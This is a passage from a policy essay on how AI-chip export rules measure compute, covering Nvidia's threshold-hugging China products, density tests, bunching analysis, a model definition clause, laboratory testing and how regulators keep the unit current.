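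A drafter can check for this weakness before publishing a rule. For each feature the rule measures, the drafter estimates how much slower a chip would become at the work the rule is about if its maker cut only that feature to just below the limit. If the slowdown is 6%, as for the A800, the limit is easy to escape.

### Stopping just short of a line

The RTX 4090, a gaming card, scores 5,285 TPP, so the October 2023 rule required Nvidia to notify the US government before shipping it to China. In December 2023 Nvidia announced the RTX 4090D for Chinese customers. It has 11% fewer active cores and scores 4,707, which is 1.9% under the 4,800 threshold. Nvidia sold it in China at the same price as the original and said it was about 5% slower in demanding games.

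The card was exempt only because Nvidia did not design or market it for data centres. A data-centre chip with the same specifications would have needed a full licence. According to CSET, officials classify a chip by features such as a socket for fast links and by how the company advertises it. Buyers can still put gaming cards in servers. Tom's Hardware reported in November 2023 that Chinese workshops were refitting RTX 4090s with coolers suited to AI servers.

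Nvidia cut performance more selectively in 2025. The RTX 5090D has the same memory and as many general-purpose cores as the full RTX 5090, but its AI arithmetic is 29% slower, which gives it a score of 4,750. Gaming performance drops very little, because games depend mostly on the parts Nvidia didn't change.

That April, according to the Financial Times, Intel told Chinese customers that the US government now also required licences for chips with 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. In August, Nvidia released a second version of the RTX 5090D with less memory and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, 4% under the reported limit.

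Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, had tried to deter this in December 2023 by warning that if a company redesigned a chip around a particular line to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Such a threat may keep chipmakers further from the line, but it also makes the published number less useful to a company that wants to comply, because a chip takes years to develop and the government can ban it overnight.

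The January 2026 rule on chips for China instead sets conditions for case-by-case review by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory tests a sample that it chooses itself. The rule's preamble also describes the 50% cap on exports as a share of US shipments "of that product", so on that reading a chip made only for China would have a cap of zero.

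These conditions work against custom designs, but they apply only to chips that need a licence, so a new gaming card at 4,750 TPP would still avoid them. There has also been little time to test them. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in one quarter and then stopped shipping them.

### Dividing a large chip

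A limit on each chip invites makers to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. An H100 cut into four would give four chips of 3,958 TPP, all under 4,800, which a buyer could link together again. To prevent this, the Bureau of Industry and Security added a second measure in October 2023:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

Dividing a chip divides both numbers equally, so the density stays the same. A whole H100 and a quarter of one both have a density of 19.4 (15,832 ÷ 814). The table shows how the rule combined the two measures for data-centre chips. "Notice" means that an exporter had to apply at least 25 days before shipping to China or another arms-embargoed country.

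| TPP | No licence | Notice | Full licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | any density | – | – |
| 1,600 to 2,400 | below 3.2 | 3.2 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 2,400 to 4,800 | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
| 4,800 or more | – | – | any density |

Under these bands, a maker has to divide an H100 into ten pieces, each with 1,583 TPP, before the pieces fall outside the controls. It can't then bond the pieces to one circuit board, because CSET explains that the TPP of chips bonded to the same board is added together. The count therefore depends on how the chips are attached. Nvidia sold its H20 in servers that plug eight modules into one board, with a combined TPP of 18,944. Presumably each module counted separately because it could be unplugged.

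CSET suggests that officials wanted to lower the TPP limit to 1,600, but that this change alone would have caught old data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Density separates old chips from new ones, as a comparison of two Nvidia products shows.

| Chip | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Density | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (2017) | 2,000 | 815 | 2.5 | 900 | No licence |
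| L4 (2023) | 1,940 | 294 | 6.6 | 300 | Full licence |

The L4 and the uncontrolled chip have almost the same arithmetic speed, but the uncontrolled one has three times the memory bandwidth. The L4 does the work with about a quarter of the electricity, which matters to someone building a large cluster. Still, density measures how efficiently a chip uses silicon, so a rule that relies on it will restrict some small, efficient chips while letting through larger ones that are at least as capable.

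Makers can also lower the density by adding area, which includes memory on the die but not separate memory stacks. Suppose a chip has 2,000 TPP on 400 square millimetres, for a density of 5. If the maker enlarges the die by 250 square millimetres to hold more memory, the density falls to 3.1 and the chip no longer requires notice, although the extra memory has probably made it faster at running models. The rule excludes dies made with older, flat transistors from the area, so a maker can't lower the density by adding cheap, obsolete silicon. A chip built entirely from such transistors would have an area of zero and no defined density, but one more sentence in the rule could fix this.

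Adding area can lower a chip's density only so far, because chipmaking machines can print a die of at most about 858 square millimetres. A chip that scores 2,400 or more needs over 1,500 square millimetres to get its density below 1.6. The fastest single-die data-centre chip that escapes control therefore scores just under 2,400. Nvidia designed the H20 specially to meet US limits, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, and it scores 2,368.

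### Half a B300 at half the price

The B30A, a chip that Nvidia reportedly planned for China in 2025, shows that buyers may lose little when a chipmaker splits a product into smaller chips. The B300 has two processor dies and eight stacks of memory. The B30A would have had half of each, and so half the arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) gives reported prices of about $22,500 for the B30A and $53,000 for the B300, so two B30As would have cost less than one B300.

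IFP estimated the total cost, including components other than chips, of matching a B300 cluster's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth with twice as many B30As. Each item is weighted by its share of the B300 cluster's cost.

| Item | Weight | Cost with B30As, relative to B300s |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 71% | 1.1 |
| Network between servers | 19% | 2.0 |
| Energy | 10% | 0.8 |
| Total | 100% | 1.24 |

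So dividing the chip would have added about a quarter to the cost, or "about 20%" in IFP's summary. This estimate assumes that a server with eight B30As would cost 55% as much as one with eight B300s, a guess IFP based on H20 and H200 prices. If it cost 65% as much, the extra cost would be 38%. Either way, a government that wanted a Chinese company to have the chips could cover the difference.

Both chips have the same density, as the rule intended. But the density test was not needed here, since the B30A's reported score of 30,000 TPP is about six times the 4,800 threshold. IFP says the chip exceeds the control threshold more than 18 times over, but that figure uses the 1,600 threshold for dense chips.

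The January 2026 limit for case-by-case review has no density test. At 30,000 TPP, the B30A exceeds the 21,000 limit and still faces a presumption of refusal, but one die of the older B200, sold on its own, would pass. That half-B200 would be exactly as fast as the B30A at 16 and 8 bits, so a maker could bring the B30A under the limit by disabling a third of its 4-bit speed. For now, the requirement that a chip already be on sale in the United States prevents this. A rule that copied this rule's two numbers without that requirement would allow it.

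Limits on totals don't have this problem. Four hundred B30As use up the Bureau's November 2026 allowance for linked data centres just as 200 B300s do.

### Changing what the number describes

A company can also change a reported figure without changing the product. Nvidia advertises the RTX 4090D at 1,177 trillion AI operations per second, a figure for 8-bit arithmetic with sparsity. Multiplying that by eight bits gives a score of 9,416, almost twice the export limit. The card is legal because its score without sparsity is half that, just under the limit.

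Nvidia kept the label "AI TOPS" for its next generation of gaming cards but switched to 4-bit arithmetic. The RTX 5090's advertised 3,352 is about 2.5 times the RTX 4090's 1,321, but measured in TPP, the newer card is only 27% faster. This was ordinary marketing and misled no licensing officers, but a legal limit based on the advertised figures would have changed meaning within one product generation.

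The October 2023 rule deals with most of this. It counts only dense speed, and the Bureau of Industry and Security assumes that speed is the highest the maker claims in its own literature. A company therefore can't give customers one figure and officials a lower one, but it could still leave a format out of its literature. So a drafter should keep the theoretical peak as the legal test, as the rule does, and treat the maker's claims only as evidence.

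The meaning of "GPU" has been less stable than any of these figures. In March 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company would start counting each die as a GPU, and it named its planned rack of 72 two-die Rubin packages the NVL144. By January 2026 Nvidia was calling the same rack the NVL72. A rule that let each customer buy 1,000 GPUs would have allowed 500 Rubin packages under the first naming and 1,000 under the second. Total TPP is the same either way, because two dies at 70,000 each add up to one package at 140,000.

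Some designers also misdescribe chips to the foundries that make them. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule narrows the ways to overcome the presumption that a chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip.

### Avoidance and ordinary design

A reduced specification is weak evidence of gaming, because makers routinely disable parts of chips for reasons unrelated to export law. Large dies often have defects, and switching off the faulty blocks lets a company sell them anyway. The die in the RTX 4090 has 144 processing blocks, of which the standard card uses 128 and the RTX 4090D uses 114. Nvidia also sells chips with slower links to customers who don't need fast ones.

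A reduced chip is stronger evidence of gaming when its maker sells it only where the limit applies and cuts mainly the feature that the limit measures. The H800 fits well. It used the same silicon as the H100 but had links at less than half the speed, so a buyer with a free choice would have had little reason to accept it unless the price was much lower.

Nvidia has maintained that it followed the rules as written. It said in 2022 that the A800 met the government's clear test for reduced export control and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". It also said it had consulted US officials extensively while developing the RTX 4090D. This defence has considerable merit. Companies rely on a published limit to know what they may sell, and if a chip just below that limit is dangerous, officials have set the limit in the wrong place or measured the wrong thing. Sales to China are also large enough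 to matter to chip companies' research budgets. CSET notes that Intel got 27% of its 2023 revenue there, and warns that controls could push Chinese customers towards domestic suppliers.

A promise that nobody can reverse a cut should be checked. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. Intel first disabled a feature of its Alder Lake processors with microcode, a low-level form of software, and only later disabled it physically. A laboratory that tests a chip as delivered would not notice which method the maker had used. A rule should count disabled circuits in full unless the maker has disabled them permanently in the hardware.

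### Looking for bunching

Economists who study taxes look for bunching, an excess of people who report incomes just below a threshold where the tax rises. A regulator can look for the same pattern in chips. If chipmakers design around a limit, there will be too many chips just below it and too few just above, compared with the fairly even spread of scores expected if they ignored it.

A simple version of the test takes four steps:

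1. List the chips that makers launched after the limit was published.
2. Keep those with a score within, say, 5% of the limit on either side.
3. Count how many are below it.
4. Work out how likely so uneven a split would be if each chip were equally likely to fall on either side.

By chance, seven or more of eight chips would fall below only 3.5% of the time. Variants of one design should count as one chip, since a single decision produced all of them.

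Four Nvidia products for China show the pattern the test looks for.

| Chip | Full version's TPP | Reduced TPP | Limit | Distance below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090D | 5,285 (RTX 4090) | 4,707 | 4,800 | 1.9% |
| RTX 5090D | 6,704 (RTX 5090) | 4,750 | 4,800 | 1.0% |
| H20 | 15,832 (H100) | 2,368 | 2,400 | 1.3% |
| L2 | 1,940 (L4) | 1,544 | 1,600 | 3.5% |

A fifth, the L20, scores well above 1,600, but its density is about 3.14, just under the 3.2 line. These are well-known cases rather than a fair sample, so they can't serve as the test. They do show that bunching is different from harm, because the limit removed 85% of the H100's arithmetic speed and only 11% of the RTX 4090's, yet the resulting chips are about equally close to their lines. A regulator who finds bunching should next compare each chip with its full version.

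The launch date matters because officials sometimes set a limit to fit a product that already exists. The A100 is 4% above the 4,800 limit, and AMD's MI325X is 0.4% below the 21,000 limit. Both chips were on sale before the limits were set, so their positions are evidence of how officials chose the limits, not of how the makers designed the chips.

Nobody seems to have published a study of whether AI chips bunch just below regulatory limits. The best starting point is probably CSET's dataset of more than 900 products. CSET gave priority to checking chips with a TPP of at least 1,600, so the data is weakest just below that line, where any bunching would appear. Customs records have a similar gap, because exporters have to identify controlled chips on their invoices but not a chip at 1,590 TPP. Requiring makers to report every data-centre chip above half the limit would fill this gap at little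 cost.

### Catching chips nobody meant to restrict

A limit can also cover chips it was not meant to restrict. The US rule's list of covered chips names graphics processors, neural processors and several other types, but not CPUs, the general-purpose processors that run ordinary software. CPU designers have since added circuits for multiplying matrices, and some CPUs now score high enough to need permission. CSET found that 13 of Intel's Xeon server processors appeared to require notice before export to China. Three Tachyum Prodigy processors and Tesla's D1 might need a full licence. The D1 is a doubtful example of over-inclusion, since Tesla designed it to train AI models.

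CPU makers rarely publish operations per second, so exporters have to calculate the figure themselves. The rule doesn't specify which clock speed to use. Intel's Xeon 8592+ has 64 cores that can each do 2,048 8-bit operations per cycle, on two dies with a total area of about 1,500 square millimetres.

| Clock speed used | TPP | Density | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1.9 GHz | 1,992 | 1.3 | No licence |
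| All cores boosted, 2.9 GHz | 3,041 | 2.0 | Notice |

Officials left the exporter to choose which clock speed to use, and that choice determines whether the processor is controlled. CSET used the boosted speed, which seems right for a measure of theoretical peak performance, and asked the Bureau to publish a standard.

Exempting CPUs by name would solve Intel's problem but open a loophole. Some cloud companies already run AI models on CPUs, and CSET points out that extra CPUs could free China's scarcer AI chips for training. A maker could also keep adding matrix circuits to a processor and still call it a CPU. Exempting chips that get only a small part of their value from AI arithmetic would be safer, but it is unclear whether anyone could define that category. Without a definition, CSET expects Intel and AMD to do what Nvidia did and sell versions in China with the matrix circuits switched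 off.

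## Testing a draft unit and keeping it current

Officials could have discovered the Xeon's clock-speed problem before publishing the October 2023 rule by asking two people to score the processor separately. A drafter can run that test and five others on a set of real chips:

1. Two people working separately from public documents reach the same score.
2. A chip with more of every relevant feature never scores lower than one with less.
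3. Dividing a product, or combining two, does not lower the total.
4. The unit ranks chips in roughly the order that measured work does.
5. An inspector can check the score on a physical chip.
6. A chip of an unfamiliar design still gets a sensible score.

### Five candidates on the same chips

The table gives each reference chip's size in H100-equivalents under five candidate units. The memory column uses whichever of TPP or memory bandwidth gives the higher count, assuming a rule sets both limits at the same number of H100s.

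The last two columns are estimates. Several makers have stayed out of MLPerf rounds, so the benchmark column uses the roofline model to predict how fast each chip would finish a job on which an H100 spends half its time reading prompts and half writing replies. The price column weights speed at 5/9 and bandwidth at 4/9, which are the invented coefficients from the hedonic example scaled to add up to one. Both columns use 8-bit speed, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also uses for its H100-equivalents because developers now widely run models at 8 bits and increasingly train them at 8 bits too.

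| Chip | 16-bit speed | TPP | TPP or memory | Benchmark (estimate) | Price weights (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| H100 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| B300 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Rubin | 4.0 | 8.8 | 8.8 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| MI325X | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Ironwood | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
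| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Groq, first generation | 0.19 | 0.38 | 24 | 0.75 | 2.4 |

All five units give similar counts for Google's Ironwood, which has a little over twice the H100's arithmetic speed and bandwidth. The counts differ most for Groq's chip, from a fifth of an H100 to 24 H100s. The H20's count varies eightfold. Both chips have unusually high bandwidth for their arithmetic speed. The first two units leave bandwidth out, the third counts it in full, and the last two average it with arithmetic speed. The gap between Rubin's counts of 4.0 and 8.8 comes from its fast short number formats.

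The figure for Groq's chip is 24 if memory on the processor counts, but it would be 0.38 under the US definition, which covers only DRAM.

Measured results can be much further apart than these estimates. Li's *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (2026) introduced an Epoch AI index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index rates a GB300, the rack version of the B300, at about 25 H100s for agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks with software tools. The GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. The same silicon in eight-chip servers gets about half the rack version's rating.

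Memory capacity probably explains some of this, since long tasks need large caches. SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference* lists 268 gigabytes of usable memory for the B300 and 80 for the H100. Relative performance also depends on the model. By NVIDIA's own figures, a GB300 system has up to 15 times the throughput per megawatt of an H200 system on one large model, and up to 80 times on a larger one. No single conversion factor between those two chips would be right for both models.

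### How the candidates do on the tests

Even plain arithmetic speed can fail the first test. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) gives figures for Huawei's 384-chip system that work out to 600 trillion 16-bit operations per second for each Ascend 910C, but the reference table lists 752 trillion. The draft treaty's limit would allow an owner 26 of the chips by the first figure and 21 by the second. SemiAnalysis lists Nvidia's B200 at 9,000 trillion dense 4-bit operations per second, while the version in Nvidia's racks does 10,000 trillion. The November limit on data centres serving Chinese companies works out to 333 chips at the lower speed and 300 at the higher.

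Benchmarks do worse on this test because the result also depends on how the operator runs the system. Nexithon Technologies describes a Rubin rack that produced about 48,900 tokens per second when it handled 1,536 requests at once and about 800 when it handled five. Each user got 32 tokens per second in the first case and 161 in the second.

The second test is that the H200 should never score below the H100, because it differs only in having better memory. Both 16-bit speed and TPP pass, though neither gives the H200 any credit for its memory. Benchmarks can fail this test. AMD's MI300X has about a third more 16-bit speed than the H200 and a tenth more memory bandwidth, but Wccftech's *MLPerf v5.1 AI Inference Benchmark Showdown* charted results in which 16 MI300Xs produced 27,185 tokens per second and eight H200s produced 31,383. Entrants could change the model in that part of the contest,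 and 16 chips are harder to coordinate than eight, so the chips themselves may not explain the difference. A price-based unit fails if the regression gives some feature a negative weight, which Pakes warned can happen.

Averages fail the third test. Suppose a maker splits a chip equal to one H100 into two chips, one with 90% of the arithmetic and 10% of the bandwidth, and the other with the reverse. A customer could use the first to process prompts and the second to generate replies. The pair still counts as 1.0 under 16-bit speed or TPP, but as 0.6 under the price weights and 0.36 under the benchmark estimate.

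Taking the higher of two scores for each chip has the opposite weakness, because combining chips lowers the total. The divided pair would count as 1.8, which no maker would want, but a B300 and an H20 count as 5.0 separately and 3.9 in a single package. The remedy is to add up arithmetic and bandwidth separately for the whole group, then take the higher total. US licence applicants already do this for arithmetic, since they have to add up the TPP of every chip in each item they export, according to a copy of the regulations at CustomsMobile.

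A price-based unit fails the fifth test, since nothing on a chip shows what it sells for. TPP with a memory score does best overall, as long as the score covers memory on the processor and TPP and memory are totaled separately. TPP alone is enough for a rule about training. Both TPP units still have trouble with the fourth test, because they rate the B300 above the H100 by far less than the 25-fold gap on agentic work. A rule mainly about agents would also need a benchmark.

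### A model clause

A definition for a rule that covers both training and running models could read:

1. A chip's arithmetic score is its peak dense speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length, in whichever supported number format gives the highest result.
2. Peak dense speed is the theoretical maximum when the chip computes every value, at the highest clock speed it can hold with all its arithmetic units working. A multiply-accumulate is two operations. Operations emulated in software do not count separately.
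3. Bit length is the length of the longer number in the multiplication, without any scale factor that several numbers share.
4. A chip's memory score is the highest rate, in gigabytes per second, at which it can read any memory of 100 megabytes or more in which a program can choose to keep a model's weights.
5. A chip is everything in one package. Disabled circuits count unless the maker has disabled them permanently in the hardware.
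6. One H100-equivalent is an arithmetic score of 15,840 or a memory score of 3,350.
7. For a group of chips, each score is added up separately. The group's size is the larger total in H100-equivalents, without rounding. A group exactly at a limit is within it.
8. The scores that apply are those in the public register on the day of the sale or inspection. If documents or tests disagree, the higher figure applies until the regulator decides. An increase applies to chips already installed 180 days after publication.

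The phrase "whichever supported number format" prevents the owner from choosing the format. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists treaty proposals that would regulate clusters above 10^17 or 10^18 operations per second. Without a stated format, reaching the lower limit could take about 25 Rubins, counted at 16 bits, or three, counted at 4 bits. The phrase also covers unusual bit lengths. AMD's MI355X runs 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones, so it scores about 60,000 at 6 bits and 40,000 at 4.

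The clock-speed wording settles the Xeon case in favour of CSET's reading. The emulation wording prevents a software release from changing a chip's score, and the scale-factor wording keeps NVFP4 counted as four bits.

The memory definition was the hardest part to write. Covering all memory on the processor would include caches, which hold temporary copies of data from slower memory. The MI300X has a 256-megabyte cache, larger than the entire memory of a first-generation Groq chip, and reads it at up to 17,000 gigabytes per second. The clause excludes this cache because the hardware, not the program, controls what is stored there. The 100-megabyte minimum excludes the small working memories inside ordinary GPUs. A maker could design a 99-megabyte memory to escape the clause, so this minimum belongs in a schedule that the regulator can amend.

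The sixth point defines the reference chip by two fixed numbers, not by name. A drafter should also avoid confusion with Epoch AI's unit of the same name. Epoch AI says its choice of 8 bits usually makes no difference. That is true for Ironwood, but a B300 counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's statistics and 3.8 under this clause.

The last two points are the tie-breaks. Existing texts differ on how to treat a total that exactly equals the limit. The treaty covers clusters "greater than" 16 H100-equivalents, while the US threshold for chips covers a score of 4,800 or more. Applying the higher figure in a dispute gives the maker, which has the best information, a reason to settle it quickly. The 180 days are a guess at how long an owner would need to register a cluster or move some chips elsewhere.

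### A register and the people who test for it

Outside researchers hold most of the public data that a register would need. Epoch AI's *Machine learning hardware* covers more than 180 chips, but it leaves out CPUs and many entries have gaps. CSET's *A Growing Yard* includes CPUs but warns that its table is "not a compliance tool". A regulator could start from both and require chipmakers to file the missing figures. Each entry should identify the exact chip version, cite a dated document, and record the chip's speed in every number format, the size and speed of each memory, and link bandwidth.

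The January 2026 US rule on chips for China is a working model for laboratory testing. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the laboratory to be headquartered in the United States, test there, and have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. For every shipment, the laboratory certifies that TPP, DRAM bandwidth, link bandwidth and the amount of memory in the package are "at or below" what the exporter declared.

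A speed test can prove that a chip is faster than its declared speed, but it can't rule that out. If a laboratory measures 700 trillion operations per second on a chip declared at 990 trillion, better software might still reach 1,200 trillion. The laboratory therefore also has to establish how many arithmetic units are active, how fast the clock can run, and whether anyone could undo the manufacturer's limits on the chip's performance.

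The rule sets no minimum size for the laboratory's sample. Testing one chip is enough to catch a false specification that applies to every chip of that model, but catching a few faster chips mixed into a shipment requires testing many more. If 1% of a large batch were faster than declared, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of the faster chips only 18% of the time, while a sample of 300 would do so 95% of the time.

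Exporters also choose and pay the laboratory, which gives it a reason to favor them. The Bureau can revoke a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and exporters that use it then lose access to the easier review until they find another laboratory. This power lets the Bureau remove careless laboratories, but it could also discourage laboratories from reporting findings the government dislikes. It would be better for the regulator to assign laboratories from an approved list, charge makers a standard fee, and give written reasons for removing a laboratory.

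Benchmarks cost more to keep up to date. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceMAX* describes tests that run every night on hundreds of chips, because software releases only days apart can change the results. *AgentX InferenceXv3* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) values the dataset for a newer agentic test at $3 million. Chipmakers may also help develop the benchmarks. According to Forkast, Artificial Analysis worked with Nvidia on AA-AgentPerf, its test of how many agents a system can run, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports that Nvidia's GB300 handled 41 times as many agents per chip as the H200. The result may be accurate, but a regulator shouldn't let a company help write the test that determines its own limits. Private benchmarks are more useful as a warning that the official score needs review.

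### When to review, and who decides

A yearly review on a fixed date would catch gradual drift. The regulator should have to publish its decision even when it changes nothing, because otherwise nobody can tell a considered decision from neglect. Some events should bring the review forward:

- a chip in a new number format or with a new kind of memory goes on sale
- two of the candidate units differ by more than a factor of three on a chip that companies buy in large numbers
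- makers' products begin to bunch just below a limit
- measured work per official unit has doubled since the last review

The last trigger could be met quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Capacity for agentic work per unit of 8-bit computing capacity therefore grew about 1.8-fold, and at that pace it would double in roughly 15 months.

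An expert panel can judge cases that a formula handles badly, such as Groq's chip, but most people who understand a new chip well work for its maker or a competitor. Members should disclose their interests, and companies should be able to give evidence without having a vote. The panel should publish its advice before officials act on it, so that everyone can see where the officials departed from it.

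The European Commission's power to change the 10^25 threshold is an example of a faster legal procedure. Ansari notes that the AI Act gives no formula for updating the threshold, and that Erben and colleagues recommended raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission changes the threshold by consulting experts from the member states and adopting a delegated act, a kind of secondary law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Changing the unit would require new legislation, because the Act itself defines a floating-point operation.

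The next table compares these arrangements. Apart from the EU's objection period and the $3 million, the times and costs are rough judgements.

| Arrangement | Time to a result | Main cost | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register entry from documents | Days | Some hours of staff time per chip | Every new chip |
| Laboratory test | Weeks | Engineers and sample chips | Disputed or unusual chips |
| Continuous benchmark | Overnight, once built | Hundreds of chips, and data worth up to $3 million | Detecting drift |
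| Expert panel | Months | Experts' time | New designs and changes to the formula |
| EU delegated act | Three to six months after adoption | Consultation and legal work | Changing a threshold |
| New legislation | Often years | Political attention | Changing the unit's purpose |

### Protecting the method from pressure

Statistical agencies have long dealt with governments that dislike their numbers. To protect themselves, they usually publish their methods, fix release dates in advance and announce changes before anyone knows the next figure. In January 1995 Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, threatened to take away the Bureau of Labor Statistics' funding if it did not quickly correct the consumer price index, which many economists thought overstated inflation. A lower index would have slowed the growth of pensions and raised tax revenue. In January 1999 the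 bureau adopted a formula that lowered measured inflation, but only after publishing its research and an experimental version of the index.

These protections depend on politicians leaving the staff alone. Argentina's government replaced the official in charge of the consumer price index in 2007, and official inflation then ran far below private estimates for years. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. Even if politicians interfere, a published formula lets outsiders recalculate a chip's score from the register and show that someone has changed it. Consumer price indexes are harder to check because agencies keep most of the underlying prices confidential.

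A compute regulator can add some protection by separating two jobs that the Bureau of Industry and Security now combines. One office, whose head serves a fixed term, would calculate scores, and another would set the limits. Officials who wanted to allow more exports would then have to raise the limit openly rather than adjust a weight.

People who benefit from an old method can also block a correction. Britain's National Statistician concluded in 2013 that the formula behind the retail prices index did not meet international standards, but kept the formula because so many contracts used the index. When the statistics authority later tried to correct the formula, the Treasury refused consent for any change before 2030 because the government had sold bonds whose payments depended on the index. Owners of large clusters could similarly object that they bought their chips under an old score. An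 AI rule should state from the start that scores can change, and that owners are entitled to notice of a change but not to keep the old score.
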